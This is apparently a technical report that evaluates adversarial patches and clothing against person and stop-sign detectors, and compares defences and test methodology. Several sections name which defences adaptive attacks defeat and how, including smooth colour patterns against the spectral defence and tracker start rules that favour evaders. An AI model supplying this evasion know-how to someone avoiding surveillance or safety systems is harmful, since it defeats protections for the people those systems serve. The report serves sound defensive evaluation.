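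A detector's overall recall can depend heavily on the mix of target sizes. *GLH* reported YOLOR-CSP's recall in each size band without an attack. A rough calculation from those figures puts its overall recall at about 75% on a dataset with 10% small, 30% medium and 60% large targets, but about 56% on the surveillance footage from the abandoned-luggage study, which has mostly small objects and no large ones.

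Results for attacks also depend on the dataset. Researchers often test patches on the Inria pedestrian photographs, which average about 630 × 650 pixels. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, note that driving footage has a higher resolution and that pedestrians usually fill less of the frame. They took patches computed on Inria photographs and tested them on several driving datasets. One patch, made on YOLOv2 with an earlier method called T-SEA, succeeded on 31% of people in KITTI and 50% in BDD100K, averaged over seven other detectors. They don't report a random-pattern control for each dataset, so some of the difference may come from how easily any patch disturbs detection in each dataset.

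### When mAP exaggerates an attack

A fall in mAP can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Suppose a person fills a 40 × 100 pixel box, and a patch on their chest makes the detector draw one 40 × 45 pixel box above the patch and another below it. Each has an IoU of 0.45 with the person's full box, so neither reaches the required 0.5. The evaluator records one miss and two false alarms, although a guard would see two boxes on the person. A single box around only the head and shoulders would likewise count as one miss and one false alarm.

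Cao and colleagues argue that such cases shouldn't count as successes against a self-driving car, because the car would still brake for a badly placed box. The usual attack success rate doesn't solve the problem, since it applies the same IoU rule. They propose a practical attack success rate, which they calculate in two steps:

- A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps theirs at all.
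- An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

The practical rate is the share of images that count as successes. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The attackers computed the patterns on YOLOv2 and had no access to Faster R-CNN. The reference is the detector's own output on the unaltered images, as in several earlier studies.

| Patch on the person | mAP | Usual success rate | Practical success rate |
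|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch | 74.7% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| NAP, a natural-looking patch | 65.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P³A, the new study's own patch | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

The T-SEA patch lowered mAP by 29 points more than the random pattern did, but its practical success rate was only 3 points higher. It also lowered mAP more than the natural-looking patch and the 2019 patch did, even though its practical success rate was lower than both of theirs. Much of its effect on mAP probably came from split, loose or extra boxes on people the detector had still partly marked.

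The practical rate is stricter than the usual one about boxes but more lenient about images, because hiding one person in an image counts as success. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person and on 59% of images with four (1 − 0.8⁴). This explains how the practical rate can be higher than the usual one, as it is for the random pattern. It also makes rates from crowded scenes and scenes with few people incomparable.

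In a crowd, the rule about boxes can also understate how well an attack works. If two people stand shoulder to shoulder and the detector boxes only one of them, that box may overlap the other person's by a few pixels. The second person then doesn't count as hidden, even though the detector missed them. For a street camera, a better rule would count each person as detected only if they clearly have their own box.

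Cao and colleagues also measured how long a person stayed undetected on video. In a small outdoor test, a car drove slowly towards a pedestrian with a printed patch. The longest unbroken run of frames without a detection lasted 2.3 seconds for their patch and between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds for three earlier ones. When the pedestrian held blank paper instead, the detector found them reliably. A test with one stationary pedestrian is too small to rank the patches, but the measure is useful because a gap of 0.17 seconds means little if the detector finds the person in the frames before and after it.

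### What clean accuracy does predict

Accuracy on clean images predicts performance in ordinary bad conditions better than performance under attack. DetecBench found a strong positive correlation between mAP on clean images and mAP on degraded ones. Part of this correlation comes from the detectors' different starting scores. If fog halved every detector's mAP, one that started at 60 would fall to 30 and one that started at 40 would fall to 20. Their order would stay the same, although neither would be more robust.

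Pathak and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of its clean score that a detector keeps on degraded images. They still found that this share rises roughly linearly with the clean score. Together, the two studies are good evidence that detectors with higher clean scores usually perform better on degraded images.

There are large exceptions. GLIP-T and the largest version of YOLO-World had nearly the same mAP on clean COCO images (46.6 and 47.5), but on pixelated images GLIP-T kept 56% of its score and YOLO-World only 27%. Pathak and colleagues attribute most such differences to the backbone. Detectors with similar backbones were similarly robust, while the amount of training data and the wording of prompts made little difference.

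A detector that copes well with degraded images may still be vulnerable to adversarial patches. A small version of Grounding DINO kept 60% of its mAP under pixelation, more than twice the share that any YOLO-World model kept. But in the October 2026 patch tests described earlier, the attack succeeded much more often against the smaller Grounding DINO model than against YOLO-World, although the reverse was true at a lower confidence threshold.

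A likely reason for the difference is that fog or blur affects an image in the same way whichever detector receives it, while a white-box attack searches for the changes that most damage one particular detector. A detector that has learned to use more of the evidence in an image can lose some of it to fog or blur and still find the target. But a high score on ordinary images is not evidence that a detector has no weakness for a white-box attack to find.

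The link between a detector's accuracy and its performance under ordinary degradation still matters for evasion, because many evaders will have no computed pattern. Someone who relies on distance, dusk or bad weather is using conditions in which more accurate detectors tend to do better. But they may still not be good enough, since some of DetecBench's degradations, including two kinds of motion blur and a simulated fog, caused almost all the detectors to fail.

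### Benchmarks built around attacks

Some benchmarks are built from attacked images. *APRICOT* (2019) contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles and in different light. The patches were designed to fool three detectors trained on COCO. It was difficult to keep a patch working in uncontrolled conditions, but some worked, occasionally even on a detector they weren't designed to fool.

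The patches in *APRICOT* were meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there. The paper is evidence that printed patterns can affect detectors outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how well they hide an object.

*REAP* (2022) is closer to the problem of evasion. It uses more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. The researchers worked out each sign's geometry and lighting so that software can place a digital patch on it at a realistic angle and brightness. Patches were less of a threat than earlier work had suggested, and their success in simpler simulations poorly predicted their success in this more realistic one.

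The two benchmarks cast doubt on published attack results as well as on detector scores. Many published patterns had little effect in PADetBench's simulator, and similarly, a patch that nearly always works when pasted flat onto a photograph may often fail on a sign seen at an angle in shadow. A high clean score is no more informative as a result, but a tester can't replace it with a success rate from someone else's attack.

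Neither *APRICOT* nor *REAP* tests whether a pattern hides a person, let alone one who is distant or partly covered, so an operator worried about such people needs a different test.

### A test for small and partly hidden evaders

The test should measure recall at a false-alarm rate that the operator can accept. The tester first runs the detector on ordinary footage from the camera and finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps false alarms to, say, ten an hour. That threshold stays fixed for the rest of the test. Using the same false-alarm rate for each detector lets the tester compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. Adjusting the threshold for the attacked images would be unfair, because an operator doesn't know when someone will attack.

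The tester then groups the targets by size and visible fraction, and records each target in three versions:

- without a patch, to measure how often size and cover alone cause a miss
- with a plain grey patch, to measure the effect of covering part of the body
- with a pattern of the same size from an adaptive attack, designed for this detector, its settings and any defence it has

The invented results below show how to read such a test. All the figures are recall at the same threshold.

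| Targets | No patch | Grey patch | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in clear view | 98% | 95% | 45% |
| Large, half hidden | 60% | 52% | 20% |
| Small, in clear view | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Small, half hidden | 20% | 18% | 14% |

If 85% of the targets in a benchmark were large and in clear view, and each of the other groups made up 5%, overall recall without a patch would be 90%. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the detector misses four in five small, half-hidden people even without a patch.

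The best remedy also differs between the rows. In the first row, the pattern causes most of the misses, so a defence against patches could help a great deal. In the last row, the detector misses most people even without the pattern, so such a defence could raise recall by only a few points. A longer lens or a second camera angle would help more.

The tester should count targets rather than images and match boxes to targets at two IoU thresholds. One is the usual 0.5, and the other is lower, perhaps 0.1, to accept a loose box that a guard would still notice. A large gap between the two results would suggest that the attack mostly moves or splits boxes. The tester should also report false alarms under attack separately, because extra boxes may alert the guard or hide a real detection among false ones.

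A fourth column could show how well a pattern computed on a different detector transfers, but it shouldn't replace the adaptive attack. A transferred pattern may fail because the detector is robust or because the pattern is poorly suited to that detector.

### How many trials are enough?

A test with no misses can still be too small to show that misses are rare. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the *p* for which

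(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 50 trials, *p* is 0.058, so a detector that found all 50 targets could still miss nearly 6% of targets in the long run.

| Trials, all without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to controls. In *NaturalAE*, the plain stop sign caused no failures in 45 indoor attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 6.4% if the attempts were independent. The study's conclusion holds because the attack succeeded 73% of the time. A control failure rate of 6.4% would matter much more for an attack that succeeded 10% of the time.

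To show a miss rate below 1% in every group and version, the example test would need 299 targets in each of its four groups, or 1,196 in total, each recorded three times. A single miss would raise the requirement for that group to 473 targets. A smaller sample is enough when the detector misses many targets. With 100 targets and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

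Comparing two detectors takes more data than many patch studies have used. A tester needs about 350 targets per detector to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% miss rate from a 40% one, if the two samples are separate. Testing both detectors on the same images usually reduces that number, because differences between the images then affect both detectors.

Trials also have to be independent. Consecutive video frames of one person have almost the same pose, light and background. The 69 frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian in Cao and colleagues' road test therefore amount to one trial. A tester would do better to count each approach by a different person, on a different day or route, as one trial.

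A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If a pattern fails to hide any of 299 people, the tester can be fairly confident that its success rate is below 1% in the conditions tested. Another pattern might still succeed, so the tester should repeat the attack with different starting points and objectives, then test the strongest resulting pattern on people whose images were not used to compute it.

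## Which defences help, and do they protect small targets?

The best published defences restore much of a detector's ability to find people who are near the camera and in plain view, even when the attacker designs the pattern to defeat the defence. We have much less evidence about small or half-hidden people, because most tests use the Inria photographs, in which people tend to fill much of the frame. For these harder targets, we have to infer a defence's effect from how it works.

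Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are AP for people at an IoU of 0.5.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the detector attacked images with correct labels while it is still learning. If *θ* stands for the detector's parameters, *L* for its error and *S* for the changes an attacker may make, training looks for

min over *θ* of the average over images of ( max over *δ* ∈ *S* of *L*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) )

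The inner maximisation step attacks the current detector. The outer minimisation step adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the loss the attack causes, and the two steps alternate until training ends.

Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang applied this to object detectors in 2019, using faint changes to every pixel. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on faint changes and patches together. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The software places the patch at random within the object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector's error is most sensitive. It also changes each pixel in the image by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

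The faint changes were essential to the defence. Against a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method, Faster R-CNN scored 37.3% with no defence and 35.4% when trained on patches alone. Adding the faint changes raised the score to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%.

The table compares PBCAT with ordinary training and with training on faint changes only, a method from an earlier study of how the backbone affects robustness. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover whole outfits, and software rendered them on a 3D figure. The attacker had full access to each trained detector.

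| Detector | Training | Held patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Faint changes | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Faint changes | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
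| DN-DETR | Faint changes | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT helped in all nine cases, but some gains were small. On FCOS, a grid detector, it raised the score against the held patch by only 4 points over ordinary training, and training on faint changes alone made FCOS much worse. Li and colleagues trained FCOS and DN-DETR, a detection transformer, with weaker patches than they used for Faster R-CNN, so we can't tell from the table which design benefits most.

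The defence seems to reduce detection on ordinary images only slightly. Faster R-CNN's score on unattacked Inria photographs fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. But these images are easy for a modern detector, and the score would barely change if the detector got worse at finding distant people.

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on unattacked images much more for YOLO models. Li and colleagues left them out because adversarial training of a detector needs a backbone that has itself been adversarially trained, and nobody had published one for YOLO's custom networks. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving YOLOv8 a ResNet-50 backbone and training it on faint changes. It scored only 66.3% on unattacked Inria photographs, compared with 96.0% for Faster R-CNN after similar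 training. The Faster R-CNN results may therefore not carry over to cameras that run YOLO.

Li and colleagues don't report results by target size. PBCAT might help small targets, because it scales each training patch to the object's box, and many objects in COCO, its training set, are small. On a person in a 16 × 48 pixel box, the patch would be about 14 pixels wide. Any benefit would still be limited by how much detail the camera recorded.

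The closest evidence is a test on COCO, with a separate patch computed for each object. PBCAT raised Faster R-CNN's AP for people from 17.5% to 34.5%. That is far below the 77.6% it reached with PBCAT on the Inria photographs, perhaps because COCO contains more small and partly hidden people. The attack was also different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of size.

### Finding the patch and removing it

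Other defences clean the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. They rely on patches looking different from the rest of the scene. LGS smooths abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, while Jedi detects unusually disordered areas. SAC and NAPGuard use a second network trained to recognise patches. NutNet instead uses a network trained on normal images and rejects blocks that don't resemble them.

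*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine of these defences on 11 detectors. Averaged over detectors and hiding attacks, AP was 30.7% with no defence, 76.5% with NutNet, 76.1% with PAD and 75.9% with NAPGuard. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video at 25 frames per second.

The number of stages in the detector made little difference with NutNet. The one-stage YOLOv3 scored 85.4% and the two-stage Faster R-CNN 84.0%. Deformable DETR reached only 66.6%, although it had started from 4.6%.

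A defence that locates patches well doesn't always protect the person wearing them. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. The defences also located large patches better than small ones, yet detectors were worse at finding people wearing large ones.

The study doesn't isolate the cause of this, but a likely one is that the patch hides part of the body, which removing the patch doesn't reveal. On a person who fills a 40 × 100 box, a square patch with sides one fifth of the box's diagonal covers 12% of the box. A patch with sides 50% longer covers 26%. Even if the software finds either patch perfectly and paints it black, the detector receives an image of a person with a black square over part of the body. A defence that removes patches this way can therefore do little better than the detector does when the person is covered by a plain grey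 patch.

This matters more for someone who is already partly hidden. If a car covers the bottom 40% of the same person, the smaller patch takes up 19% of what remains visible.

Errors in placing the mask also matter more for small targets. If the software masks a patch plus a 4-pixel margin on every side, the mask for a person in a 110 × 270 box is about 66 pixels wide and leaves much of the body showing. For a person in a 12 × 30 box, the patch is about 6 pixels wide and the mask about 14, which is wider than the person. PAD had a related problem in tests with printed patches, where it tended to mistake people for patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* varies patch size rather than person size in its main comparison, so it doesn't measure how often a defence masks out distant people.

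Defences differ in how much they lower a detector's score on ordinary images. In Li and colleagues' tests on unattacked Inria photographs, SAC left Faster R-CNN's score at 96.2%, while Jedi lowered it to 92.3%. UDF, which surrounds the image with a computed frame, lowered it to 69.1%.

Defences that learn what patches look like also depend on their training examples. SAC scored 4.2% against AdvCloak, a patch outside its training data. After retraining on a new collection with many more kinds of patch, it scored 71.3%, although the collection's training images didn't include AdvCloak either. Ad-YOLO, which trains the detector to recognise patches as a class of object, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% with the same retraining.

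### When the attacker knows about the defence

The averages above come from patches computed against the detector without its defence. Li and colleagues attacked the detector and defence together. The two columns below use different images and different sets of patches, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Patches that ignore the defence | Patches that target the defence |
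|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |

NAPGuard and LGS lost most of their advantage, and LGS ended up performing worse than the undefended detector. An attacker can get past LGS with a smoother patch. Jedi kept more of its advantage, probably because less disordered patches are also weaker.

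*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that PAD resisted adaptive attacks well. It attributes this partly to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to change the patch. This kind of protection is weaker than Jedi's, because an attacker with a better way to calculate those changes might still succeed.

These defences did little against adversarial clothing. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that didn't use their kind of adversarial training, including the five in the table, and none scored above 6.0% against either of two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. A pattern that covers a whole outfit is harder to locate as a patch, and removing it would remove most of the person.

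### Redrawing parts of the image

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) replaces suspicious areas with new content instead of blanking them out. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained to fill gaps in ordinary photographs. The software divides the image into a 32 × 32 checkerboard, hides the white squares and uses the model to redraw them from the black ones. It then does the reverse and joins the two sets of redrawn squares into a complete image. Patches usually change more than the rest of the scene, because the model has learned to draw normal content. The software sorts all pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces only the group that changed more.

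| Detector | No attack | No attack, DisPatch | Held patch | Held patch, DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0% | 93.4% | 49.8% | 90.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3% | 96.5% | 51.0% | 93.2% |
| DETR | 94.5% | 95.4% | 65.6% | 93.2% |

On ordinary images, DisPatch slightly lowered average recall over several IoU requirements, from 71.8% to 70.5% across the three detectors, though it otherwise appears to do no harm. Under attack, it raised the same measure only from 62.7% to 66.7%, a much smaller gain than in AP. Average recall usually includes low-scoring boxes, so many of the attacked people may still have had a box, but with a score too low to be useful. Measuring recall at the score threshold used in practice would show how many of these people DisPatch recovers.

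Ma and colleagues tested the DisPatch defence against a printed patch, counting a person as missed if no matching box scored above 0.9. Indoors, DisPatch reduced the miss rate from 99% to 20% for YOLOv3 and from 42% to 2% for Faster R-CNN. Such a high threshold exaggerates misses, and the published results don't include a control with a plain patch.

The adaptive test is less convincing because its patches were weak. Ma and colleagues designed patches to survive redrawing, and DisPatch still kept YOLOv3 at about 90%. But even without the defence, YOLOv3 scored between 76% and 86% against these patches, compared with 50% against the original patch. The researchers conclude that evading the defence conflicts with fooling the detector, but a better attack, computed through the redrawing step, might do both.

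DisPatch has no results by target size, although Ma and colleagues chose the checkerboard with small objects in mind. In one example with a coarser grid of 16 × 16 squares, the model damaged a person's head and feet and a snowboard. The finer grid reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It divides a 512 × 512 pixel image into squares 16 pixels wide, so a target of 10 × 10 pixels can fall entirely inside one square. The model then has no part of the target to work from and may draw an empty street instead. Because that area has changed a lot, DisPatch is likely to put the empty street into the final image.

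This could happen without any attack, since the sorting step always produces two groups, even when there is no patch to find.

Shrinking a 1,920 × 1,080 frame to 512 × 512 would also reduce a person of 20 × 60 pixels to about 5 × 28. Tiling would avoid that, but DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, so the eight tiles in the earlier example would take about 2.6 seconds per frame. That might be acceptable for searching recorded video but not for a live alarm.

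### Blurring areas of high contrast

The spectral defence starts from the observation that adversarial patterns tend to contain stronger contrasts than ordinary clothing, at several scales. To measure contrast, the software takes each block of four pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and calculates

- *h* = (*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*) / 2, the difference between right and left
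- *v* = (*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*) / 2, the difference between bottom and top
- *q* = (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*) / 2, the difference between the diagonals

The strength of the contrast is √(*h*² + *v*² + *q*²). If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, the strength is 0.6. The software averages this with the strengths of the eight neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the result exceeds a threshold, 0.17 at the finest scale. It then repeats the calculation on blocks of 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pixels, doubling the threshold each time.

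At the coarsest scale, a small person can look like an adversarial pattern. The person in the 16 × 48 box shrinks to about 10 × 31 pixels when the image is resized to the 416 × 416 used in the tests. Each averaged value at this scale covers an area 24 pixels wide, so it includes both sides of the body and the background on either side. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the software may mistake the outline of a small object for an adversarial pattern and mask the whole object.

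One defence runs the detector four times, on the original image and on versions blurred at one, two and three scales, and merges the boxes. The detector can still find a small person in the original if blurring erases them from the other versions. But the original also contains the attacker's pattern, so if a small target is visible only there, blurring doesn't counter the attack, and detection depends on the detector's own training.

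Partly for that reason, Zhang and colleagues combine the blurring with adversarial training on faint changes. The table shows what the blurring adds to that training when the attacker knows about both defences. The T-shirt patch covers a larger area than the held one.

| Detector | Blurring | No attack | Held patch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | No | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
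| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| FCOS | No | 93.9% | 30.5% | 7.2% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| FCOS | Yes | 94.8% | 77.5% | 49.0% | 66.6% | 31.8% |
| YOLOv8 | No | 66.3% | 38.3% | 43.5% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 64.7% | 60.5% | 50.4% | 67.3% | 53.1% |

These are the highest scores in this report against the held patch and AdvTexture among defences tested under comparable conditions. The gain for YOLOv8 is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average lead of 10.15 points over earlier defences, but its results include LGS with adversarial training at 53.14%, which cuts the lead to 4.67 points.

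The defence lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 37.4% to 34.9%. Zhang and colleagues don't break this loss down by object size, so it's unclear whether small objects account for most of it. Running four passes also increased processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

The argument for combining the two methods has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a faint change to the pixels produces only weak contrast at every scale. But they rely on the reverse, that a pattern with weak contrast must be a faint change, which doesn't follow. Repainting a black coat white greatly changes every pixel on it but adds no contrast within the coat. An attacker might therefore get past the blurring with broad, smooth areas of colour, a kind of pattern that Cheng and colleagues found works at long range. One of the adaptive attacks rewarded low contrast, and Faster R-CNN still scored 88.0%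 against it, so the gap may be hard to exploit. This evidence is experimental, though, and comes from people close to the camera.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Most of the defences above were designed for patches of a fixed, fairly small size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first tested larger patches against FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong values inside the network. At the normal patch size, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53%, compared with 37.3% without a defence. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker knew about FNC, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

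The researchers then computed a single pattern to fool several defended versions of Faster R-CNN at once and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if no box with a confidence above 0.5 matched the person. It succeeded in 96.06% of frames against the undefended detector and in over 64.84% against each of nine defended ones. The nine included LGS, SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard, FNC and a detector trained on faint changes.

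These percentages come from only two wearers, so they are less precise than they look. But a defence that fails in most frames for both wearers has a serious problem.

Neither PBCAT nor the spectral defence, which came later, was among the nine. Both papers report much better results against clothing, so they can be read as replies. The spectral study also tested Faster R-CNN on videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT outfits, and with both parts of the defence the detector scored 100% on each. However, those outfits were designed to fool the undefended detector, and there were six videos of each. If each video counts as one independent trial, six trials without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%.

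PBCAT and the spectral defence might do much worse against the clothes study's attack, which neither defence's paper includes. AdvTexture has to repeat like a tile and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, which limits the attacker, but the clothes study dropped both restrictions. In its digital tests, the detector trained on faint changes scored 5.97%, whereas the same kind of detector scored about 30% against AdvTexture and 40% against AdvCaT in the other two papers.

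The three papers and both clothing attacks share an author, Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University. His group knows these attacks well, so its tests are more demanding than many. Still, an attempt by outsiders to break the two newer defences would be more useful than another test by the people who built them.

None of these clothing results are reported separately for near and distant people. At a distance, an outfit covers more pixels than a patch because it is larger. For the person in the 16 × 48 box, a patch with sides one fifth of the box's diagonal covers about 100 pixels, while clothing could cover several hundred. A defence that works against distant patches may therefore fail against distant clothing.

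### A different detector for every frame

A white-box attacker needs to know which detector to attack, so *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps changing the detector. For every frame, a small network turns random numbers into adjustments to the detector's parameters, producing a new group of, for example, ten detectors. Each one also transforms the image in its own random way before processing it. The attacker may know the whole system except the random numbers.

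Generating complete detectors would be impractical, because the generator for a small YOLO model would need 635 million parameters. AdROD keeps the original parameters *Θ* and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *Θ*′ = *Θ* + *BA*, which reduces the generator to about 10 million parameters. AdROD trains only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of known attacks.

Keeping every box that any of the ten detectors reports would also keep every false alarm, so AdROD uses the amount of disagreement among the detectors to separate attacked objects from ordinary false alarms. Wu and colleagues found that the detectors disagree more about attacked objects. They report that AdROD outperformed five other defences, and they tested it with Faster R-CNN as well as YOLO. It is intended for driving, for example to stop a car at a stop sign that carries a patch.

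On a small onboard computer, running ten detectors cut the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. AdROD therefore has a second mode that runs one detector and turns on the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

That mode suits a car approaching a sign it has already seen, but it is weak against an evader who wears a pattern from the start. If the detector has never found a person, that person can't disappear from its records. The detector is especially likely to miss someone who first comes into view far away, when their score is low even without a pattern. The continuous mode doesn't have this problem, and ten slightly different detectors might even find some small targets that one would miss. They may also disagree about small, blurred targets that nobody has attacked, and a test on such targets would be needed to show whether the system keeps or discards them.

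### Guaranteed detection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern of a stated kind can hide a particular target. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, does this by masking parts of the image. In simplified form, the software draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, each with a different side masked. It then runs the detector on every copy and pools the resulting boxes.

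Suppose a patch lies somewhere on the left of the image and a person is on the right. A copy of the image with the left side masked hides the patch, so its pattern can't affect the result. If the detector finds the person in that copy, no pattern in that position could have prevented it. To certify the person, the software checks that, for every position the patch could take, the detector finds the person in at least one copy that hides the patch completely.

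The masking doesn't require knowledge of the patch's size or position, but the proof covers only patches up to a stated size, and the basic version assumes there is only one patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that the computation required rises exponentially with the number of patches.

In that benchmark, when attacks met ObjectSeeker's assumptions, it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 43.7% to 71.5%. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 86.1%. ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch, and when Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the image, it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 51.0% to 18.4%. It also lowered the score on unattacked images from 96.3% to 88.6%. Two people with patches in the same image could therefore make ObjectSeeker's guarantee inapplicable.

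An AP score under one attack does not measure the share of targets certified. A buyer should ask for that share separately for patches on the target and patches elsewhere, because the two could differ greatly. Any mask that removes a patch on someone's chest also removes much of the person, so the detector has to recognise them from what is left.

Almost nothing of a small target may remain visible. The benchmark used 30 lines in each direction, about 21 pixels apart in a 640 × 640 image. If a person fills a 110 × 270 box and has a patch 58 pixels high at the centre, the nearest horizontal line below the patch leaves at least 85 rows of the body visible. If the box is 16 × 48 and the patch is 10 pixels high, only 19 rows lie below the patch, and the nearest line may fall beneath the feet. The vertical lines are no better, because the whole person can fit between two of them. More lines would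 help, but they would mean more copies to process, and the detector would still have to recognise a distant person from 19 rows of legs. A certificate is therefore more likely to cover a distant person when the patch is well away from them, such as on a bench, than when it is on their coat.

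## Do laboratory results carry over to deployed systems?

Laboratory results do not always carry over to deployed systems. Attacks that hide stop signs from a detector in many video frames have mostly failed against the sign recognition systems in cars on sale. But a pattern that transferred poorly in digital tests repeatedly drew consumer drones towards the person carrying it.

A deployed system runs its detector on video rather than a single image, and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames. Manufacturers rarely publish their models, so an attacker usually has to develop an attack on a different model and rely on it transferring to the deployed one. A car or drone may have other sensors, and a surveillance system may send its alerts to a person.

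### Staying unseen on video

Suppose a patterned coat makes a detector miss its wearer in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the wearer would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of staying unseen for 30 frames, which is 1.2 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. To have an even chance of staying unseen for a minute, the wearer would need a miss rate of about 99.95% per frame.

But successive frames of one person are far from independent. At the other extreme, the coat might work in every frame on nine walks out of ten and in no frame on the tenth. The average miss rate would still be 90%, but the wearer would go undetected on 90% of walks instead of 4%. If 30 frames amounted to five independent chances to detect the wearer, the figure would be 59%. The miss rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how a deployed camera will perform unless the tester also reports how long the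 misses last.

### How tracking can help either side

A tracker's rules for starting and ending a track affect whether the evading target or the system tracking it has the advantage. A common rule starts a track only after the detector has found an object in *H* consecutive frames and ends it only after *R* consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses *H* = 4 and *R* = 6.

Requiring four detections in a row before starting a track removes false alarms that last only a frame or two, but it also helps an evader. If frames are independent and the miss rate is 90%, the detector has a 96% chance of finding the wearer at least once in 30 frames, but less than a 0.3% chance of finding them four times in a row. An operator whose software reports only established tracks would almost never be alerted to the wearer. At a miss rate of 50%, the software would start a track about 64% of the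 time.

Once a track exists, the rule for ending it helps the operator, because the tracker waits for several misses in a row. At a miss rate of 50%, the chance that the next six frames are all misses is only 1.6%. At a miss rate of 90%, that chance is 53%. Even then, a tracker that waits for 40 misses in a row would have only a 1.5% chance of ending the track after the next 40 frames, but it would keep reporting objects for longer after they had left.

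### Hidden stop signs and a whole driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found them in each stretch of road. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and braking control, and deleted detections of the simulated sign to match the measured rates.

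The test covered five pairings of attack and detector, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in conditions where it stopped reliably for a plain sign. Yet the attacks had succeeded in up to 71.2% of individual frames.

The 71.2% comes from Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 attack on YOLOv2, and the detection rates by distance explain most of it.

| Distance to the sign | Plain sign detected | Altered sign detected |
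|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
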